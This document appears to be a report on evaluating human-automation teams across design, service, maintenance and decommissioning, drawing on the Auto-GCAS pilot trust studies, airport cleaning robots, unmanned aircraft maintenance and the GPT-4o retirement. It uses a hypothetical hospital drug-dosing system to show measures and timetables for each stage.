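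Findings about people are more likely to last, but this needs checking across versions. IIHS concluded that all three Volvo groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. Groups A and B were less distracted with it on in the first half of the month and more distracted in the second half. In the second half, the difference from manual driving was clear only in group B. The odds ratio was 1.2 for group A and 1.3 for group C, and both confidence intervals include no difference. The direction of the effect stayed the same through two updates, but its size and timing changed.

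Three versions are also a small sample. Even if an effect appeared clearly in all three, and they were a random sample of all versions, the share of all versions with the effect could be as low as 37 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Evidence from other manufacturers' systems helps more than evidence from another group of drivers with the same software. The Tesla drivers who learned to time their attention warnings used a different car with a different warning system, so their behaviour makes it more likely that drivers generally learn what a system allows.

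Data from a long study can also serve as a baseline for later research. Reagan and colleagues suggest using theirs as a benchmark for a less refined version of the automation. To make that comparison, later researchers need the original definitions, the recruitment rules and preferably the video, because a change in what counts as distraction can affect the results as much as a change in the drivers.

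The objection is strongest when an update changes the division of work. If the dosing system starts giving drugs without asking a nurse, a study of how carefully nurses check its suggestions has little left to measure. But if the system only becomes more accurate, nurses still have to notice its remaining errors, and evidence on how their attention changes as errors become rarer will be more useful after the update than before.

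## Following a system from design into service

Designers have to guess how people will use a system before anyone has used it. The designers of the drug-dosing system, for example, might assume that nurses read each proposed dose before confirming it. If nobody writes this assumption down, testers may never check it. If wrong doses get through two years later, the hospital won't know whether nurses never read each dose or stopped doing so after the system went into service.

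An evaluator can turn each assumption into a claim that a measurement could contradict. For example, "nurses will check the doses" can become "after a month's experience, nurses on an ordinary shift catch at least 85 per cent of planted wrong doses", which specifies the people, conditions, behaviour and threshold. Designers can check this claim with a mock-up, testers can check it on a trial ward, and the hospital can check it every quarter once the system is in service. If nurses catch 92 per cent at the design stage, 88 per cent in testing and 74 per cent in service, the evaluator knows that the claim failed in service and can look for what changed after testing.

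The comparison works only if a few measures stay the same at every stage. For the dosing system, these could be planted errors of equal difficulty, three trust questions and one definition of an override. Other measures can change between stages, since a question about the layout of a mock-up is useless two years later.

The people usually change too, from volunteers to ordinary staff. To check whether that explains a fall in performance, the evaluator can ask some of the original volunteers to repeat the test once the system is in service. If they still catch 88 per cent while other nurses catch 74, the volunteers were probably never typical.

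### An aircraft that pulls up by itself

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is a rare case in which researchers studied users' trust both before and after a system entered service. It takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, usually because the pilot is disoriented or has lost consciousness in a hard manoeuvre.

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe how the system works. It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects the aircraft's path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot.

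The designers of Auto-GCAS put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third, although avoiding collisions was the reason for building the system. Pilots can switch it off, and they had often switched off earlier ground-warning systems because of false alarms.

Flight tests in 1997 quantified "do not impede". Pilots flew towards the ground, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. The researchers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground.

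This result also ruled out a system that only warned the pilot. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to respond reliably to a warning, so a useful warning would have to come at least half a second earlier than pilots would welcome. The aircraft therefore had to recover automatically.

Testing also changed the pilot's power to override a recovery. Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, said that an override in the wrong direction lasting only 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude, according to a record published by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The designers therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery, but kept a switch on the control stick that cancels the recovery.

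### Engineers, test pilots and managers

From 2012 to 2014, a team led by Nhut Ho, an engineering professor, studied the people who had developed Auto-GCAS, treating engineers, test pilots and managers as three separate cases. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report on the test pilots in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*.

| | Engineers | Test pilots |
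|---|---|---|
| Sample | 15 surveyed, 12 of them interviewed | 15 surveyed and interviewed |
| Experience with Auto-GCAS | 1 to 20 years for the 13 flight-test engineers | Median of 2.5 years |
| Comfortable with a computer that does the whole job, then tells the human | 80% | 65% |
| Trust, by their own account | Started too low, ended slightly too low | Started too low, ended slightly too low |

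The researchers also watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences and meals. The pilots were too busy for the planned two-hour interviews, so the researchers moved some of the questions online and kept the interviews to an hour or less.

The team left its results on managers for a later paper, but most of the pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the programme's managers. The pilots also described decision-makers elsewhere who put combat systems ahead of safety systems, and some who thought that good pilots don't crash. Supporters of Auto-GCAS therefore presented it as an improvement in combat as well as safety.

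To record how trust had changed, the researchers gave participants a graph of trust against capability. Points on the diagonal meant that trust matched the system's capability. Eleven pilots marked where their trust had started and where it currently stood. Most had moved from well below the diagonal to just under it, which the researchers attribute partly to the "healthy skepticism" that test pilots learn in training.

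This is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks. The pilots made both marks after they had come to know the system, so the graph shows how they remembered their trust changing. The capability axis also showed capability as the pilot perceived it, so a pilot who wrongly believed that the system never failed, and trusted it completely, would be exactly on the diagonal.

The engineers also predicted which level of automation pilots would accept, and 46 per cent named the level that most pilots had chosen. Niedober and colleagues see this as a sign that the engineers understood the pilots' needs. But 80 per cent of the engineers had chosen the same level for themselves, so some may have assumed that pilots would agree with them.

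Both groups had helped to develop the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the groups too positive about it. Their paper and the one on engineers call for a field study of operational pilots, who had no part in building the system.

### What happened in the squadrons

Auto-GCAS entered service in September 2014. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) reports that Air Force researchers used questions from the case study in a planned four-year study of operational pilots. They intended to visit bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, and sent out a large survey in April 2015.

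*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) covers the first year. The researchers used semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but can follow up on answers. The topics included how pilots' opinions had developed, how well they understood the system, what stories they had heard and whether they flew differently. The researchers concluded that pilots generally liked Auto-GCAS and trusted it appropriately, and that reports of lives saved had helped build that trust.

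Three of the designers' assumptions show what this sequence of studies established and what it left open.

| Assumption | Evidence before service | First year in service | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoveries won't start early enough to annoy pilots | Pilots in flight tests accepted 1.5 seconds | Pilots generally liked the system | Unwanted recoveries per 1,000 flight hours |
| Pilots will fly as they did before | Three of 15 test pilots said it would change how they flew | A display cue could change how pilots fly | Lowest height on comparable flights, with and without the cue |
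| Pilots will leave the system on | Some test pilots thought their colleagues needed it but they didn't | Pilots generally liked the system | Share of flight time with it on |

The display cue in the second row is a pair of arrowheads that move towards each other as the aircraft nears the ground and meet when the recovery begins. Some test pilots valued the advance notice because it let them pull up before the system did, but others feared that pilots would use the arrowheads to judge how low they could go. One test pilot was already more comfortable flying lower because of Auto-GCAS.

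Ho and colleagues list the cue's possible effect on flying among their unanticipated findings, although test pilots had been arguing about it before the system entered service. A written list of assumptions would have made this effect one of the first things to check. Koltai and colleagues had already outlined an experiment that could test it. Some pilots would fly a simulator with the arrowheads and others without them, and researchers would compare how far each group's altitude changed from its own baseline.

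### False alarms and stories

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that test pilots trusted Auto-GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. In the squadrons, trust also depended on how pilots explained faults. They tended to blame hardware problems, which helped preserve their trust in the system as a whole.

Pilots may often be right to blame a sensor, but they can seldom diagnose a fault from the cockpit. If the real cause is a software error, they will go on trusting software that they should doubt. An evaluator could check pilots' explanations against the maintenance records for the same flights.

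Most pilots will never need Auto-GCAS to save them, so much of what they know about it comes from other people. Before it entered service, some of that information was wrong. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS had failed to prevent the crash of an aircraft that didn't have it installed. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had actually used a different system.

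Later stories were more favourable. Slides that the Air Force cleared for release in May 2017, published in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), describe "fierce resistance" from pilots but also four confirmed saves. *Auto GCAS*, an undated web page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft and includes cockpit-display video of the rescue of a student pilot who had passed out. Air Force Reserve Command describes a rescued pilot's visit to the squadron that had tested the system.

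These rescues are good reasons to value Auto-GCAS, but they also make better stories than uneventful flights or an irritating recovery. At each wave, an evaluator could ask pilots for the most recent story they had heard, then check it against the incident record. If the share of accurate stories rose from half to nine-tenths, pilots would be better informed, even if their average trust stayed the same.

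### What the interviews can't establish

The interviews revealed the concern about the arrowheads, but they can't show how often unwanted recoveries happen or whether pilots really fly lower. They also can't show what caused a change in trust, because the pilots gained experience, heard about rescues and learned about the system's faults during the same months.

The number of rescues is not enough to judge how useful the system is either. Suppose that twice per 100,000 flight hours, pilots used to get into a dive that would end in a crash, and that Auto-GCAS prevents 98 per cent of these crashes. If pilots then fly lower and get into twice as many such dives, the number of rescues will double and the system will appear twice as useful.

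| Per 100,000 flight hours | Dives | Saves | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auto-GCAS | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Auto-GCAS, pilots fly as before | 2 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| Auto-GCAS, pilots fly lower | 4 | 3.92 | 0.08 |
| Auto-GCAS, pilots fly lower and it prevents only 80% | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The last row matters because the designers' figure of up to 98 per cent refers to past accidents, so it depends on pilots flying as they did before. If protection fell to 80 per cent, there would still be fewer than half as many crashes as without Auto-GCAS, but 20 times as many as its designers expected. Unlike a count of rescues, flight recorders could show whether pilots are flying lower.

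### Evidence from unfinished systems

The four-year study came after decades of development, but evaluators often have to work with a system that is still changing. Wang and colleagues, for example, reviewed 200 hours of flight tests of an optionally piloted two-seat light aircraft. Its software let it taxi, take off, cruise and land while a pilot supervised from on board or from the ground.

The flights from 2021 to 2023 were meant to develop and demonstrate the software, and nobody measured trust at the time. Afterwards, two test pilots and three engineers watched the cockpit video, looked at the flight data and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the software. They also estimated how much trust each moment had required. Five of the paper's seven authors worked for the aircraft's developer.

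The curves they drew cover phases of sample flights. Estimated trust grew slowly during cruise, when the software flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot. Required trust was highest during landing. These patterns are plausible but do not show whether the crew trusted the software more in 2023 than in 2021.

The pilots' recorded behaviour may be more useful to a later evaluator. During take-off, a pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the software, and researchers could code the same behaviour from video once the aircraft is in service. Takeover counts would need more interpretation, because pilots sometimes took over on the ground when the software accelerated and braked too gently for their taste. A takeover could therefore mean impatience or distrust.

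Performance scores can be even harder to interpret. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2020 exercise at a US Army base in which soldiers in one armoured vehicle controlled an armed robotic vehicle. Four crews each completed seven live-fire engagements and needed 70 points out of 100 to qualify in each. Two crews qualified in all seven, one in six and the least experienced crew in three, a total of 23 out of 28.

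However, the soldiers chose to do many tasks manually, even after substantial training. When a crew qualifies by steering the vehicle manually, this shows that the soldiers and the weapon work but provides little evidence about the autonomy. The vehicle's operators gave it an average of 1.6 out of 7 for trustworthiness, and its gunners gave it 3.5. The gunners also rated its self-driving ability at only 2, although they hadn't used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners may have picked up the operators' opinion.

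The soldiers had good reasons for caution. The displays had technical problems, and for safety the vehicle could drive only slowly in autonomous mode. Engineers may fix these faults, so the low ratings don't show that soldiers will reject a later version.

Trials of an unfinished system can also miss problems that the finished one will cause. Suppose a crew uses an autonomous function 50 times a week. If the prototype fails once in every ten uses, the crew sees five failures a week and gets regular practice at catching them. If the finished version fails once in a thousand uses, they see one failure every 20 weeks. Complacency is unlikely with the prototype but a serious risk with the finished version, so a prototype trial may find no complacency only because the system was too unreliable to encourage it.

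Later decisions should therefore give less weight to a prototype's scores and trust ratings than to the assumptions it was used to test. The evaluator should record how much of each task the autonomy did. If a crew scores 90 with the autonomy doing 10 per cent of the driving, and 85 a year later with it doing 80 per cent, the scores come from very different teams.

### Ready to work, or ready for people to use

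Engineers commonly rate a technology's maturity with technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system ready for the field. These levels do not cover whether people can use the technology. In September 2021, the American National Standards Institute approved a matching scale of nine human readiness levels, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022), one of whose engineers helped develop it. The US Department of Defense has since adopted the standard (USD(R&E), *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels*, 2025).

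The two scales are meant to advance together. Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards* explains that at level 4, engineers test components in a laboratory while human-factors specialists model the work, test parts of the task and compare possible designs. Testing with representative users should start no later than level 5, according to HFES, the professional society that publishes the standard.

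A system's technology readiness and human readiness can be far apart. The National Academies describe an AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions. It proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of conditions there that its developers discovered only in the field. The National Academies don't score the system on either scale, but it would have rated highly in a review of the technology alone, even though its human readiness was clearly low.

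A simulation can also include features that the real equipment can't provide. Boring gives the example of an advanced nuclear reactor whose control room does not rely on existing control systems. Designers could try out its screens with operators before the equipment behind them exists, but the operators might then be prepared for a system that can't be built.

Human readiness levels give a project manager a reason to delay a working system that people can't use. Their main weakness is one that Handley (2025) points out in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, which is that the standard does not explain how to produce the evidence for a score. A list of tested assumptions could supply some of that evidence. The list should accompany the score, because a single number can hide, for example, that nurses catch wrong doses during the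 day but miss them at night.

### Does an early design choice cause later failures?

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, August 2026) makes the stronger claim that risks at different stages trigger one another, often starting with the first division of work. Its taxonomy divides work with AI into task allocation, interaction, feedback and adoption. It sorts the risks into six groups: miscalibrated trust, cognitive burden, unclear accountability, loss of ability, misaligned goals, and anxiety or stress about AI.

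For example, a designer might leave people with little to do except click a button to approve the AI's output, because this is efficient in the short term. The people then become complacent and lose track of what is going on, so they miss errors that require them to intervene. Over time they also lose the skill to do the work themselves, which makes them more dependent on the AI.

Each step is plausible, and the Tesla and Volvo studies support part of the sequence, since some drivers paid less attention as they got used to partial automation. The evidence for the whole chain is much weaker. Ahmed and colleagues built their model from other people's publications and describe the strength and direction of its links as "largely untested". They cite a theoretical framework to support the claim that unclear roles cause confusion about authority, and a single study of how to design AI for decision-making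 to support the claim that passive monitoring leads to later failures.

A sequence of events is also less likely than any single step in it. If each of four steps follows from the one before it 70 per cent of the time, the whole sequence occurs only 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). A hospital that redesigned its dosing system to prevent the final failure might be preventing one that rarely happens.

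Early choices can also have both good and bad effects. Taking the recovery manoeuvre away from pilots may have encouraged some to fly lower, but it also removed the early warnings that had led pilots to switch off older systems, and it has saved lives. The taxonomy is more convincing on a related point, that a remedy for one risk can increase another. For instance, detailed explanations of an AI's output can overload people, who then accept the output without thinking. Similarly, the F-16's arrowheads help pilots anticipate a recovery but may tempt them to fly closer to the ground.

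A hospital could test such a chain by varying the first step. It could randomly assign some wards to a version of the dosing system in which nurses only confirm a dose, and others to one in which they enter their own estimate first. The evaluator would measure how long nurses look at each prescription in month 1, whether they can explain the system's doses in month 3, and how many planted errors they catch in month 6. If the nurses who only confirm doses catch fewer errors but look at each prescription for as long and explain the doses equally well, the design choice did harm, but not through the steps in the chain.

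The taxonomy's last stage is adoption, so it leaves out design choices that cause trouble during repair or retirement, such as mounting a car's lane camera behind the windscreen.

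## Evaluating maintenance and decommissioning

When a garage replaces the windscreen of a car with lane centring, a technician recalibrates the camera behind it. The driver can't inspect the calibration, so in effect the technician decides when the driver may rely on the steering again. An evaluation of the team is incomplete without maintainers, who diagnose faults, restore the system and tell other people that it is safe to use.

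Maintenance becomes more important when nobody is on board. Hobbs and Herwitz (2006), in *Human Challenges in the Maintenance of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, suggest that removing the pilot from an aircraft shifts some of the risk of human error to the people who maintain it. Hobbs, Herwitz and Gallaway (2009), in *Human Factors in the Ground-Support of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, add that maintainers lose a source of information, since no pilot returns to report a strange vibration or smell.

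### Four cleaning robots at an airport

For *Stories from the Frontline*, Kang and Fox (2022) spent 20 months studying a US airport that had four floor-cleaning robots, which also disinfected the floor with ultraviolet light. The manufacturer provided the robots free and in return tested early versions of its software at the airport. Kang and Fox shadowed managers, interviewed administrators and the manufacturer's staff, held two half-hour workshops with a total of 16 janitors, and followed two members of staff for four and a half hours each.

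No one looked after the robots full time. The robots stopped abruptly, jerked back and forth or spilled water, often when passengers came close, and janitors had to leave their routes to deal with them. One janitor complained that the robots added ten minutes to the daily routine. Some staff removed the scrubbers or emptied the water tank so that a robot could keep moving and use its ultraviolet light. In a log of operating hours, that robot would appear to be working, although it no longer washed the floor.

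The shift manager with the most training had received none in five of the 14 maintenance tasks on his checklist. He rarely met the manufacturer's technician, who tended to visit on the manager's days off. To find out whether the technician had dealt with a fault, the manager left an unused scrubber on top of the robot and checked later whether it had moved. From this he could learn that someone had been there, but not whether the repair had worked.

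The manufacturer also updated the software remotely without telling the staff. Two managers pointed out four places where a robot had hit something or strayed from its route, and believed each incident had followed an update. They may have been right, but the senior manager often didn't know when updates took place, so he couldn't compare their dates with those of the incidents.

Kang and Fox studied one airport during the pandemic, when at first only about ten of its 79 janitors were still working. They report no fault counts or repair times, so their study is better evidence of what to look for than of how common it is.

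*Inside Recycling Facilities and the Robots That "Run" Them* (2023), a university news story from Moody College of Communication, describes similar findings from a two-year study of a recycling plant. Workers there built their own tools to free trapped rubbish and checked two AI sorting robots every ten minutes, though no training manual mentioned either practice. If each check took 30 seconds, the 48 checks in an eight-hour shift would add up to 24 minutes of maintenance that no repair log would include.

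Other maintainers are easy to overlook because they work elsewhere. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) combines a literature review with real and imagined accounts of looking after robots. In these accounts, a help-desk robot had a trained team nearby, while a hospital robot depended on one highly trained person who worked remotely when something went wrong. An evaluator who only visited the ward would not meet that person. Support can also take more people than expected. The robot barista that Lim and colleagues ran for six weeks needed an on-site team of four.

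### What to measure when something breaks

These studies suggest five measures that a hospital could use for the drug-dosing system.

| Measure | How to record it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time to diagnose | From the first report until someone identifies the cause, kept separate from the time to restore service | Poor manuals, missing training or an obscure fault |
| Repeat faults | The same symptom in the same component within 30 days | Repairs that removed only the symptom |
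| Unrecorded workarounds | Watch one shift per quarter and compare it with the maintenance log | Extra work, and functions that staff have disabled |
| Dependence on the supplier | Share of faults that the hospital's own staff can fix, and hours spent waiting for the supplier | What would happen if the supplier closed |
| Reliance after a repair | Share of doses that nurses check, and planted errors they catch, before the fault and after the repair | Whether nurses' trust matches the quality of the repair |

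Diagnosis needs its own measure because people can restore a system without understanding what went wrong. Hobbs and colleagues found that technicians sometimes cleared software faults by rebooting, without knowing whether they had fixed the cause. In one incident, the computer controlling an unmanned aircraft froze during a flight and took two or three minutes to restart. The aircraft came to no harm because it already had its route stored on board.

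Maintenance contracts often use availability as the target, which can hide repeated faults:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to restore)

A dosing system is available 99 per cent of the time whether it fails every 200 hours and takes two hours to restore, or fails every 20 hours and takes 12 minutes. Over 2,000 hours, nurses would experience about ten failures in the first case and about 100 in the second. A firm paid for availability has little reason to prefer fewer failures, and may do better by rebooting quickly than by looking for the cause.

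Maintenance can also create faults. Crews take most small unmanned aircraft apart after each flight and reassemble them before the next. Hobbs and colleagues cite an error rate of roughly one in 1,000 for a single connection. At that rate, a crew that makes ten connections before each flight would have an 86 per cent chance of at least one error in 200 flights (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). In one case, part of a wing came off about seven minutes after launch, most likely because someone had attached it incorrectly. The evaluator should therefore record the last maintenance task before each failure, even if the task was routine.

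Records should follow individual components as well as whole machines. Hobbs and Herwitz compare modular aircraft to a grandfather's axe that has had several new handles and blades. If a hospital technician moves a faulty sensor from ward A's machine to ward B's, and records are kept only by machine, A's will appear to have recovered and B's to have deteriorated. A record for the sensor would show that the fault had moved with it.

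Depending on the supplier can have benefits. Hobbs and Herwitz interviewed 31 people who worked with unmanned aircraft and made ten site visits. They found that operators generally did minor maintenance themselves and sent aircraft back to the manufacturer for major repairs. This probably improves the quality of the work, because people make more mistakes in tasks they rarely do. But the arrangement fails if the manufacturer closes. *Introducing M* (2026), which presents a new research robot, describes the existing Nao and Jibo robots as commercially fragile, although researchers in several fields depend on such platforms. A hospital could check once a year whether it can manage alone by asking its own technicians to restore a test copy of the dosing system without calling the supplier.

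### When operators start relying on the system again

Suppose nurses normally check 30 per cent of the system's doses, but increase this to 80 per cent after a fault in how the system reads patients' weights. Whether they should go back to 30 per cent depends on the repair.

| | Nurses return to 30% | Nurses continue to check 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The repair removed the cause | They save time at little extra risk | They spend time on unnecessary checks |
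| The repair removed only the symptom | More errors reach patients | They catch more of the errors |

The evaluator can't tell which row applies from the nurses' behaviour alone. The technician needs to rerun the failed case and similar ones, and record the results. A week later, the evaluator can ask 20 nurses what went wrong and what they should now check, and compare their answers with the technician's record. If only six can answer, the others are relying on the system, or avoiding it, for reasons unrelated to the repair.

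The hospital could test whether better information helps by sending some wards, chosen at random, a short explanation of the fault along with the usual notice that the system is working. The airport's senior manager wanted similar information. He needed to know how each update might change the robots' routes and behaviour, but not the technical details.

### What decommissioning can test

While the dosing system is in use, a hospital may assume that its nurses could manage without it. Retiring the system tests that assumption, as well as its assumptions about who understands the system's records and who will take over its work.

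There is very little evidence on this stage. Pedersen and colleagues compared doctors' colonoscopy results before they had AI and after they lost access to it, but none of the retirements described below has a comparison of how well people worked before and after. The advice that follows therefore rests mostly on reasoning.

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, provides a useful starting point. The paper uses the term "AI debris" for what remains in an organisation after it withdraws an AI system, and divides it into six types, each with a question to identify it. A hospital could turn the questions into checks:

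| Question | Check for the dosing system |
|---|---|
| Could staff do the task competently without the system? | Give nurses an unaided test on simulated prescriptions |
| Does the way people work still assume the system's output? | Follow ten prescriptions from the doctor's order to the dose |
| Do records still contain the system's classifications? | Compare 200 of its risk labels with patients' notes |
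| Can the organisation name who is responsible for putting things right? | Ask three managers separately |
| Are particular people still suffering harm from past decisions? | Review known wrong doses and open complaints |
| Do outsiders distrust the organisation, even if the system never affected them? | Survey a random sample of patients |

Nobody has yet tested whether these questions find problems that an ordinary review would miss, but most of them are cheap to ask.

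The list should also include knowledge that nobody has written down. An experienced nurse may know that the system's warnings prompted doctors to mention kidney problems, and a technician may know that another department uses the system's weekly data file. Interviews will uncover some of this knowledge. A better check is to give a nurse from another ward the written handover notes and five difficult cases from the past year, and see where the notes fail to help.

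Duties can disappear in the same way. If the dosing system also warned about allergies, a nurse who can calculate every dose correctly may still miss an allergy. Suppose the hospital lists 24 things that the system did and assigns 21 of them to named people, but three months later only 17 are still being done. The plan left three duties unassigned, and four more lapsed after the handover. Only a follow-up would reveal those four.

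### Before, during and after withdrawal

For a planned retirement, the hospital could use this timetable:

| When | What to do | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before | Test all nurses without the system, and list everything it does | Every duty has a named person |
| Three months before | Retrain nurses, then test them on new prescriptions | Nurses reach a standard agreed beforehand |
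| Last two months | Switch the system off on one ward for a day a week, then for whole weeks, then on other wards, while a pharmacist checks every dose | Wrong doses stay below an agreed limit |
| Withdrawal | Save the records, settings and final version, and inform staff and patients | Someone outside the project can read the records |
| 1, 3, 6 and 12 months after | Repeat the test, check a sample of real prescriptions, and review duties and complaints | If results fall below the standard, retrain staff or bring back support |

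The phased handover matters because even a perfect test result leaves considerable doubt about the true error rate. If 60 nurses each calculate five doses without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, even if the 300 answers are independent. A hospital that gives 10,000 doses a month might then make 100 serious errors in that time. Pharmacist checks would catch most of them while the hospital finds out the real rate.

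Nurses may also have the skill to calculate doses by hand but lack the time. If each calculation takes two minutes longer, 10,000 doses a month require an extra 333 hours, roughly the work of two full-time nurses. Evaluators would probably discover this by switching the system off for a week on a busy ward, but they would miss it if they tested nurses in a quiet room.

Evaluators should report results separately for nurses who worked before the system arrived and those who have never worked without it. The first group may recover an old skill with a little practice, while the second has to learn it. An average across both groups could look acceptable even if only the second group worked nights.

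Frimpong's own protocol has 13 steps, numbered 0 to 12, and lists the documents an auditor should expect for each. These include an archive of the system's outputs, a comparison of working procedures before and after withdrawal, and the name of a responsible officer. But the order is awkward for a planned retirement, because the signed authorisation to withdraw the system comes at step 0, the assessment of staff skills at step 6, and evidence of retraining at step 10. Testing skills before anyone signs would let the hospital keep the system running while nurses retrain.

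If the system is dangerous, the hospital should switch it off immediately. The unaided tests then have to start the same day, with a pharmacist checking every dose from the beginning.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

The most detailed data on how users respond when a model is retired are about GPT-4o, the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how OpenAI removed the model on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after users objected. OpenAI later acknowledged that some people had needed more time to move their existing work. On 29 January 2026 it announced a second removal, which took place 15 days later, on 13 February.

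Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping the model. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style or the quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights or fair treatment | 29% |
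| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public value or ethics | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11% |

Many users therefore objected to a loss that the two models' test scores would not measure. Only 2 per cent of the posts Wu could analyse were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them.

The posts can't show how many users felt this way, because they come from 6,270 accounts that used a campaign's hashtag, with about ten posts per account, and people who switched happily to GPT-5 had little reason to join in. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, sorted the posts into categories. Wu has so far reported checks only on the coding of reasons, using 200 posts, five AI models and one human coder. For the six reasons in the table, agreement between the human and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect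 agreement.

The posts are also weak evidence of whether people's work suffered. The first removal was in effect a trial withdrawal, and in the six months that followed, OpenAI could have asked a random sample of users to do five of their regular tasks with both models. It could then have contacted the same people a month after the final removal, including any who had left. Outsiders can't fully reconstruct the comparison now, because when Wu wrote, the newest fixed version of GPT-4o available to developers dated from November 2024 and lacked the later changes to the ChatGPT version.

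### Inquiries, news reports and returned robots

Government inquiries can document harm more reliably than hashtags. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, with dual nationality as one of its risk factors. According to Frimpong, a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress. The authority still had duties to these families after the algorithm was switched off. The case provides much less information about the officials who worked with the algorithm, such as whether they kept suspecting the same kinds of claimant.

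Evidence from news reports is weaker still. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a tool that gave job applicants one to five stars and learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Reuters reported that recruiters had looked at its recommendations but had not relied on them alone. Some recruiters could plausibly have kept the tool's biases after Amazon dropped it, but Frimpong acknowledges that no public evidence shows this. Comparing the recruiters' shortlists from before, during and after their use of the tool would have been a simple check.

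Sometimes users give up a system. Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, reviews James Wright's ethnography of care for elderly people in Japan, in which robots increased the staff's workload, needed looking after and were eventually returned. Citing the book's descriptions of residents, Hundt argues that Wright and the staff may have underestimated how well one robot, a plush seal called Paro, worked. Before withdrawing a system, an evaluator should ask the people it serves as well as those who operate it, because it may burden and benefit the two groups differently.

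### What official guidance asks for

The best-known official guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its provision on decommissioning, Govern 1.7, calls for processes to phase out AI systems safely, without increasing risks or making the organisation less trustworthy. It does not specify how to measure success, how well people should perform without the system, or how long follow-up should last. A hospital could satisfy the provision with a written procedure that it had never tested.

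AI companies publish more specific information, though mostly about dates. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) draws on retirement schedules from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, which list shutdown dates and recommended replacements. Google's schedule omits the date of notice, so customers can't use it to calculate how much warning they had. It also no longer lists models Google retired before November 2025, so evaluators should save a copy of any schedule they depend on. A recommended replacement may still fail at a customer's own tasks, and only the customer can test that.

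Organisations also have reasons not to keep good records of a retirement. Frimpong concedes that the protocol asks them to document failures and name someone responsible, which could help people who want to sue them. Frimpong suggests that large buyers and regulators should require such records, and that people who report failures in good faith need some protection. Maintainers face a similar problem. Hobbs and colleagues found that operators of small unmanned aircraft kept incidents quiet because they feared competitors and the regulator. In 2009 these operators had no equivalent of the confidential reporting system that NASA ran for airlines.

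## Moving practice beyond short demonstrations

An organisation can work up to a study lasting years in stages, beginning with a small test and paying for a longer one only if the results justify it. This also limits harm, because only a few people use the system while little is known about it.

| Stage | Question | Minimum evidence | Who decides | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Can people work with it, and are there obvious hazards? | 10–20 typical users, ordinary and difficult tasks, some planted faults | Project manager and a user representative, either of whom can refuse | Users misread a critical display or can't take over |
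| Repeated sessions over weeks | Does early performance last? | The same people in at least three waves, with an unaided test | Head of the department that will use it | People miss more errors as they get used to it |
| Limited field trial | What does it change in ordinary work? | Several teams, comparison teams without the system, a target for exposure hours | Senior manager and safety officer | Harm exceeds an agreed limit, or staff can't keep it running |
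| In-service monitoring | Do the results hold for more teams and later versions? | Logs, incidents, version records and regular planted faults | A named owner who can suspend the system | A safety measure crosses its limit and retraining doesn't help |
| Review at retirement | Can people manage without it? | Unaided tests, a list of duties, a year of follow-up | The executive responsible for the service | Staff fall below the agreed standard, so withdrawal pauses |

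The organisation should write down the limits before each stage starts. By the end of a field trial, it has trained staff and rearranged shifts, and a manager who chose the system will be tempted to explain away a bad result. For the same reason, the supplier shouldn't make the decision.

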